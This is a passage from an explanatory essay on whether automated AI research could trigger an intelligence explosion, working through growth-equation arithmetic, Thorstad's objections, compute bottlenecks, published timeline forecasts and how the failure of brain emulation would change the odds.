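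| 1.0 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. This is hyperbolic growth, which no physical process could follow to the end, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that faster chips never get harder to design.

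A λ above 1 would be strange if *L* simply counted researchers, since they often duplicate one another's work. But if research effort grows in proportion to *A*, growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, for example, each doubling of *A* takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Economists therefore often work with the ratio λ/β, called the return to research, which is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves for each extra 1 per cent of research effort. In these terms, the condition for acceleration is a return above 1.

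The top row also shows that progress can accelerate while every improvement takes more work than the last. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before but uses twice as many researchers, so it takes about 1.74 times as much work. The eleventh doubling takes 256 times as much work as the first but is still quicker. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction between the work that improvements require and the calendar time they take.

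### Emulated and trained researchers in the same equation

Emulated researchers and trained AI systems can both supply *L*. They differ in how much each worker costs to run, and in whether better software improves each worker's abilities or only increases the number of workers.

The amount of hardware a worker needs affects how fast progress is but not whether it accelerates, which still depends on whether λ exceeds β. If one kind of worker needs a hundred times as much hardware as another, the same computers will provide a hundredth of the effort. With λ at 1.2, that makes progress about 250 times slower, and the 7.7 years in the table become more than 1,900, too slow to be of practical interest. Emulations may well be the kind that needs more hardware. Judging by the Fudan simulation, one human-sized model running in real time would need about 1.7 million chips, if engineers could divide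 the work evenly among them.

On quality, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple formula for the effective number of AI researchers:

*N* = *K* × *C*^γ

*K* is the computing power that runs them, *C* is how capable each one is, and γ (gamma) measures how much capability matters relative to their number. For emulations of a given person, *C* is fixed. In Shulman's model of emulations that improve emulation, effort grows in proportion to *A* only through extra copies, and only until the software can't get much more efficient.

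Engineers who improve a training method can train an equally capable model for less, or spend the same amount on a more capable one. To compare the two, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates imply that one extra point is worth as much as having about 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add roughly 4.5 points. Together, these figures imply that one doubling of *A* is worth as much as having two to four times as many researchers, through quality alone. If that is roughly right, the assumption that effort grows in proportion to *A* was not too generous, at least for the part of research that AI can do. But the estimates come from separate studies of different tasks and models, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

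Quality also helps with problems that adding more researchers can't solve. If each step of a project depends on the last, a million researchers may finish it no sooner than a thousand. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for Epoch AI in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. In the growth equation, these limits would appear as a low λ for extra copies. Faster or more capable researchers would overcome some of them, so the limits would be worst for a route that can only add copies.

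### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of machines would grow at an accelerating rate.

One objection is that accelerating self-improvement is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Rapid growth in nature usually levels off. A 1960 model extended the hyperbolic growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population is only a little over eight billion.

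The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. His main example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but only by spending far more on research, because research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

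His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast. His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars.

The last is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

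The growth equation shows that these reasons are not equally strong. The fall in semiconductor productivity sounds fatal, but it can be turned into a return to research. A doubling every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded. An eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years is about 6.7 per cent a year. This gives

λ/β ≈ 35 / 6.7 ≈ 5

This is far above 1. If chips had done their own research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply even though every doubling was harder than the last. Bostrom assumed that the industry's research effort stayed roughly constant, which makes β zero, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Thorstad is right that effort did not stay constant, but with λ at 1, correcting this only raises the ratio from 0.5 to about 0.57.

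Growth can therefore be hyperbolic despite strongly diminishing returns. Thorstad himself notes that many models used to argue for a singularity include falling research productivity. He claims that defenders of an explosion have to overcome all of his reasons for doubt, not that any one of them makes an explosion impossible.

His last reason is a stronger objection, because the condition for acceleration assumes that research effort grows as fast as *A*. If effort rose only with the logarithm of *A*, growth would eventually slow down for any β above zero. A defender can reply that a straight line may understate the gains. Chess ratings, for example, are already logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The growth equation avoids this problem of scale because it requires measuring only how much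 more research the machines get done, not how much more intelligent they have become. More efficient software also makes it possible to run more copies, even if no copy gets any better.

The bottleneck argument is still strong because it doesn't depend on how we measure intelligence. If bottlenecks limited progress to ten times its present speed, that would rule out Bostrom's model but would allow a century of progress in a decade.

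### Whether more researchers need more computers

The most debated bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

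Suppose that automation multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while the chips for experiments stay the same. If thinking can replace experiments, the company will get almost a thousand times as much research done. If every idea needs its own experiment and the chips were already busy, it will get no more than before. In the simplest case between these extremes, research effort depends on the number of researchers raised to the power of their share of the costs. A 2024 estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, which gives

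1,000^(1/3) = 10

A tenfold gain is still very large. But if research effort rises only with the cube root of the number of researchers and the supply of chips is fixed, growth accelerates only if the return to research exceeds 3.

Optimists can answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, stop failures early and test on small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But small tests may be misleading. According to a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If the best ideas work only at large scale, researchers can't find them without large experiments. In the extreme case, better algorithms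 would stop helping at all until someone built more computers.

However, this record may partly reflect what companies were looking for. They expected to have far more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount. Automated researchers with no new chips might find such algorithms. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by studying how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive. A randomised experiment on research teams would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

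Emulated researchers would face this bottleneck too. They would run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so if each researcher needs a great many chips, fewer will be left for testing ideas.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. If a process consists of two necessary computations that take equal time, and AI makes one instantaneous, the process runs twice as fast, and any further speedup has to come from the other computation. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick the low-hanging apples from a tree.

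A public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible provides some evidence of this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements, so it is weaker evidence of how AI would do on a new training method, where many easy improvements may remain.

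### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Studies of past software progress agree with Thorstad that it gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), and report that neither found self-sustaining acceleration from the accumulation of better algorithms alone. Acceleration would need an additional feedback loop, such as AI doing the research. They write the condition for that as a product of three terms:

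return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

For the first term, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of about 1. They estimate the third term at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch's index. For self-improvement to accelerate, the second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

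The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to be nearly twelve times as productive.

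The conclusion is uncertain because it depends on two numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well, the rate of algorithmic progress and Claude's effect on productivity. They chose a rate of threefold a year for algorithmic progress, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. The higher rate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which is less than the gain of 9 per cent. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress.

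The formula for effective researchers offers a cross-check. On the most favourable estimate of γ, a one-point rise in the index raises research effort by 15 per cent only if about half of all research spending goes on running AI researchers. On the least favourable estimate, even spending the whole budget on them would fall slightly short. The present share is probably small, which supports the view that the threshold is still some way off, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

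In a research note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill add no new figures but write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle whether an extended acceleration will follow, because progress can double in speed once and then continue at the new rate. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance.

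An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where results are easy to check, and improve much more slowly at running a hospital or choosing a research direction. This is an economic version of Chalmers's distinction between *G* and *H*. *G* would explode, but *H*, the capacities people care about, might not. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that quickly made it broad.

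### The September 2026 paper

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper that is much less reassuring. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, the paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They think that within two years AI could carry out most research projects that now take people months.

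They describe the same mechanism as the growth equation. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would help build better AI systems. GovAI says preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. They are not certain that it will. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), drawing on Axios, reports their view that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

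The September paper and Cunningham's disagree less than they seem to, because they define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability going to infinity in a finite time. The September paper defines it as years of progress taking months or less, which could happen even if λ is well below β.

Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1, and algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, so that it doubles in about seven and a half months. Automation then multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand. Progress becomes about 32 times as fast, and the next doubling takes a week. Each later doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and after ten of them progress is back to its old pace. But those ten doublings take about eighteen months instead of more than six years.

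With the same numbers and the cube-root bottleneck on experiments, the thousandfold increase in researchers amounts to only a tenfold increase in effort. Progress is about three times as fast at first and returns to its old pace after two doublings, which take about seven months. The result therefore depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

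Companies could help answer the question by publishing more about their research. InfoCom reports that the September paper recommends that governments make companies disclose how much of their research they have automated, how fast they are progressing and how they divide their research spending. The spending breakdown would show how much they spend on running AI researchers, on which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data.

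## What the failure of one route does to the forecast

Someone who becomes convinced that nobody will ever emulate a brain should become less confident of an intelligence explosion, by an amount that depends on what they thought of the other routes. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom argues that having several paths to superintelligence makes people more likely to reach it. He wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence, but that nobody knows which will get there first.

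### Adding up the routes

Suppose for now that the routes succeed or fail independently of one another. People end up without a superhuman machine only if every route fails, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first route succeeds by some agreed date, p₂ is the chance that the second does, and so on. Nobody knows these chances, so the ones in the table are made up, with 2100 as the date. "Other routes" means artificial evolution and anything people have not thought of yet.

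| Forecaster | Machine learning | Emulation | Other routes | Total | Total without emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about machine learning | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Optimist about emulation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The machine learning optimist's total probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.78. Without emulation it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.73. The same bad news about brain scanning would reduce the other forecaster's total by almost half.

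Emulation adds to the total probability only in cases where every other route fails. The optimist about machine learning puts the chance of that at 27 per cent and expects emulation to succeed in a fifth of those cases, which adds about 5 percentage points. The optimist about emulation puts the chance at 63 per cent and expects emulation to succeed in half of those cases, which adds about 32 points.

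The formula is easy to abuse, because anyone can raise the total by making the list longer. Ten routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total of about 40 per cent. That total is right only if the routes are independent, and a list that includes "neural networks", "deep learning" and "language models" counts much the same route three times.

### Routes that fail together

The routes are not really independent, since most of them need better computers, for example. Suppose chips are equally likely to keep improving or to stop. If they keep improving, machine learning has a 0.9 chance of success and emulation has a 0.4 chance. If they stop, machine learning has a 0.5 chance and emulation has no chance. The average chances are still 0.7 and 0.2, the same as in the forecast of the optimist about machine learning, but the total falls from 0.78 to 0.75. Emulation now contributes less than 2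 percentage points instead of 5, because it works only in cases where machine learning would probably have worked anyway.

Routes can also help one another. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, which diagrams the book's argument, has arrows from biological enhancement and from networks to both AI and emulation. More intelligent scientists would be better at developing either. If one route fails early, the others lose whatever help it would have given.

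A more serious possibility is that no machine can ever be more intelligent than a person, for some reason that nobody has found yet. Suppose the optimist about machine learning gives this a chance of 0.1 and keeps the earlier figures for the remaining cases. The total is then 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.71. Now suppose that emulation fails and nobody can say why. It was certain to fail if no machine can do it, and had a 0.8 chance of failing otherwise. Bayes' rule, which says how much to change a belief in the light of evidence, gives

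P(no machine can do it, given that emulation failed) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12

The total falls to 0.88 × 0.73, or about 0.64. Most of the drop comes from losing a route, and only about 1.6 percentage points come from the new doubt about machines in general.

The new doubt is small because this forecaster already expected emulation to fail. Forecasters who were surest that emulation would work should worry most if it fails. For the optimist about emulation, the same calculation raises the chance that no machine can do it from 0.1 to 0.18, and the total falls from 0.62 to 0.30.

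### Why the reason for failure matters

In practice, people would usually have some idea why emulation had failed. If, for example, governments decided that mapping a human brain was not worth trillions of dollars, we would learn nothing about whether machines can be intelligent, since governments might well decide that either way. The chance that no machine can be intelligent would stay at 0.1, and the optimist about machine learning would have a total of 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66.

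A second possible reason is that brains depend on too much molecular detail. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain's molecules and that this is infeasible. Engineers design computer chips so that programmers can ignore individual atoms, but nobody designed the brain, so a modeller may not be able to safely ignore its molecules.

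If Jones is right, forecasters who use the brain as a yardstick should expect AI to need more computing power. If this lowered the chance for machine learning from 0.7 to 0.6, the total would be about 0.58. But a forecaster who relies on what trained networks can already do would have little reason to lower the 0.7, since Jones being right wouldn't change what those networks can do.

The failure of brain emulation would damage the forecast most if the reason were that minds are not mechanical. If scientists copied every physical detail of a brain, checked that each simulated neuron responded as the real one had, and found that the whole did nothing sensible, that would be strong evidence for something like the dualism Chalmers considered. It could push the chance that no machine can reach superhuman intelligence far above 0.12. Even then, machines might reach it without whatever the emulation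 lacked.

The failures so far are nothing like this. Scientists have no working emulation of a roundworm, but they also lack good measurements of how strongly the worm's neurons affect one another. We should expect a model missing this much information to fail even if worms are entirely mechanical.

### If machine learning stalled

The opposite case, in which machine learning fails, is much worse for the forecast. If the failure had no known cause, the optimist about machine learning would have to raise the chance that no machine can do it from 0.1 to 0.27. The total would fall from 0.71 to about 0.20, because only emulation and the other routes would be left.

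Emulation would still be a useful fallback because it might not fail for the same reason. Machine learning could stall because nobody can think of a missing idea. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". In 2014 he thought incremental progress might be enough to achieve emulation by very roughly the middle of the century.

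Brain emulation would be a worse fallback if machine learning stalled because chips had stopped improving, since emulations need chips too. Neuroscientists might also have to do without better machine-learning tools for tracing neurons. But investors who lost faith in language models might move some of their money to emulation, which has never had much funding.

A faithful emulation would also provide only human-level AI at first. Thorstad accepts that improvements might follow quickly, because engineers could simplify the model or emulate more people. But he sees no reason to think these improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns.

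If emulated researchers then found a better kind of AI, the world would go through two transitions. *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of notes on Bostrom's book, gives his reasons for thinking the second might be less explosive than if AI had come first. The emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it. It is less clear whether the two transitions together would be safer than one.

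### The earliest route sets the date

Many people who argue about emulation care about when an intelligence explosion might happen, as well as whether it will. If there are several routes, the first to succeed sets the date, so the failure of a route that would have succeeded later doesn't change it. Nobody knows the order for certain, so the failure of a route that would probably have succeeded later changes the forecast date slightly.

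For example, suppose that machine learning has a 7 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year and emulation has half a per cent. The two rates roughly add up, and the time until success becomes as likely as not is about 0.693 divided by the total rate:

- with both routes, 0.693 / 0.075 ≈ 9.2 years;
- without emulation, 0.693 / 0.07 ≈ 9.9 years;
- without machine learning, 0.693 / 0.005 ≈ 139 years.

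The date is therefore delayed by about eight months if emulation fails and by well over a century if machine learning does. These rates are also invented, and the one for emulation is too high, since nobody could finish emulating a human brain next year.

The failure of one route would matter more if the two were about equally close to success. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding by 2050, the chance that at least one would succeed by then would be 75 per cent, and losing either would lower it to 50. If Hanson is right that emulations will come before other cheap human-level AI, the failure of emulation would also push the forecast back. But Sandberg's median date for emulation, 2064, is later than most current forecasts for AI.

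Emulation could also arrive sooner than expected. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggests that it is unusual among technologies because people would be "stealing" a finished design. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked building nearby, years of gradually improving at lock-picking would produce no nanotechnology, and then suddenly a great deal. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the work is much more likely to produce a long series of expensive, partial results. The fly models fit the essay's prediction better, since they reproduce some behaviours but not others.

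### What forecasters expect now

Several groups publish AI forecasts, and their dates differ partly because they forecast different things. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its most recent forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of its users. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and published its latest results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

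| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026: weakly general AI | One system passes a fairly easy Turing test, a test of common sense and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
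| Metaculus, July 2026: first general AI | One system passes a much harder Turing test, answers exam questions in many subjects, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: AGI | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster, if it happens before 2100 |

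The AI Futures milestone is the closest to Good's argument, because it is about machines that can design better machines. The others require abilities that an intelligence explosion may not need. An AI could be a superb AI researcher without being able to assemble a model car or outperform nine-tenths of divorce lawyers at their work. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will exist by 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, which implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

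The AI Futures dates have moved a lot this year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. With a steady doubling time of four months, lowering that requirement would by itself bring the date forward by about six months.

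In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody really knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the productivity AI adds keeps doubling, so if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as productive, the figure will go to 2, then 3, then 5. Until this autumn, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a very rapid intelligence explosion, and all of them moved their forecasts to 2027.

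Others who follow the same evidence are more cautious. Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also warns that when progress is speeding up, a small error in the estimated rate can move the predicted date a long way.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. At 80 per cent reliability, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks, but it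 is a weaker answer to METR's finding about Anthropic, because Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data.

Past forecasts give some reason to doubt the late dates as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. But forecasters who were wrong about those 18 months could still be right about 2047, because bottlenecks that have not mattered so far may matter a great deal by then.

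The inputs to these forecasts matter more to the question of emulation than the dates do. The AI Futures estimates use METR's time horizons, the productivity of programmers and the revenue of AI companies, none of which would change if every brain-scanning project closed. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask about abilities, which a machine could have by any route, so some of their forecasters may have had emulation in mind. Emulation could add some probability to the later dates, but it can hardly be why anyone expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

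### Survival as an upload

Some hopes for the singularity depend on brain emulation. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum notes that people have proposed emulation as the most promising way to create human-level AI and superintelligence, and even to achieve immortality. AI researchers have other ways to pursue the first two, but immortality as a computer program requires a program that works like a particular person's brain.

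A person might not survive uploading even if the emulation were perfect. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that the upload would have to be conscious and be the same person. To argue that it would be conscious, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that behave identically. If the final upload is not conscious, then consciousness must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced or fade while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed. He finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout.

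Chalmers is less sure about identity. If scientists uploaded Dave without harming his brain, the man who walked out of the laboratory would seem to be Dave, and the upload would seem to be a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the original would make the upload Dave. But if they instead replaced 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months, it would be hard to name a month in which Dave died, and if he survived this, he should presumably survive a faster version too. Chalmers leans towards thinking that an upload can be the same person. He would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain all at once, but would happily choose a gradual one.

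If people cannot build emulations themselves, a superintelligent machine might later do it for them. Chalmers considers having his brain frozen, or having a future AI reconstruct him from scans, recordings and writings. Uploading would then depend on an intelligence explosion, rather than the other way round. Writings alone would not be enough to identify his brain, since many different brains could have produced them, but Chalmers thinks a superintelligence could narrow the possibilities a good deal because it would know how human brains work in general.

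Thorstad also treats uploading as something that optimists expect to follow a singularity. He is concerned with people who have to decide now whether to pay for preservation. The longer they have to wait, the more likely it is that the method fails or the company storing their brains goes out of business. The decision is even harder for anyone considering preservation while still alive, which would preserve the brain better but is fatal. Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth therefore weaken the case for preservation, but they don't show that uploading is impossible. Neuroscientists might still achieve it slowly, without an intelligence explosion.

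### Human values and a balance of power

Some people hope that emulation would make superhuman machines safer. A copy of a decent person should have that person's values from the start, whereas engineers have to train values into other kinds of AI and may get them wrong. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests, more modestly, that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in a way that helps people align AI, which means getting it to act as they intend.

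Language models learn a lot about human values from text, so a machine can learn something about them without being an emulation. Emulation is necessary only if the aim is to copy the values along with the rest of the mind. *Superintelligence 27* lists some difficulties with copying them: an emulation good enough to do useful work might still be too crude to preserve someone's character, and humans are often not very nice. One participant suggested using elephants as a guide, since they are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war, but another replied that they kill hundreds of people a year.

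Missing data could also make a copy less human. If researchers can't measure everything in a brain, they may use machine learning to fill the gaps, training the model until it performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that it is much easier to find something that works than to find what the brain does. The result might behave like the original for thirty seconds and then slowly drift, as the trained parts learned in ways that no human does.

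Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes brain emulation, wants it for a different reason. He hopes that people who moved their minds into machines could improve themselves and keep a balance with artificial intelligence, instead of trusting engineers to build a superhuman AI that stays friendly. *Embracing competitive developments*, his paper, describes emulation as the most conservative of six ways to make minds independent of the brain. Emulation would give researchers access to every operation in a mind, so they could try small changes.

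Koene also suspects that human intelligence is so finely tuned that most changes would endanger survival. If so, this plan has a problem, because uploads would have to improve themselves very cautiously while engineers could redesign an AI freely. The uploads would also have to arrive in time, since an emulation that first ran in 2064 would do little for the balance if superhuman AI had been running the economy since the 2030s.

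### When emulation half succeeds

The calculations so far treat emulation as either working or failing. But Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods, to come first. He thinks this would probably be bad because programmers could get such a system to work without really understanding it. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats neuromorphic AI as a separate route, between emulation and AI that engineers build from the ground up, and compares the safety of all three.

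*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further. It argues that a true emulation would be very helpful, since it would be something like an AI with human values, but that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be harmful, because AI companies could use whatever the researchers had learned about the brain's algorithms in their own systems. It also argues that a project that made any progress would be far more likely to end up in that range than to produce a true emulation. It makes the case a little less firmly for mapping the brain's wiring, which need not reveal how the brain learns.

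The argument depends on AI companies still having something important to learn from the brain. They may not, given how far they have come without copying one. But if they do, a failed attempt at emulation could make an intelligence explosion *more* likely. For the optimist about machine learning, losing emulation lowered the total from 0.78 to 0.73. If the failed attempt also turned up ideas that raised the chance for machine learning from 0.7 to 0.76, the total would be

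1 − 0.24 × 0.9 ≈ 0.78

This is exactly where the forecast started. If the gain were any larger, the failed attempt at brain emulation would have brought superhuman AI closer.
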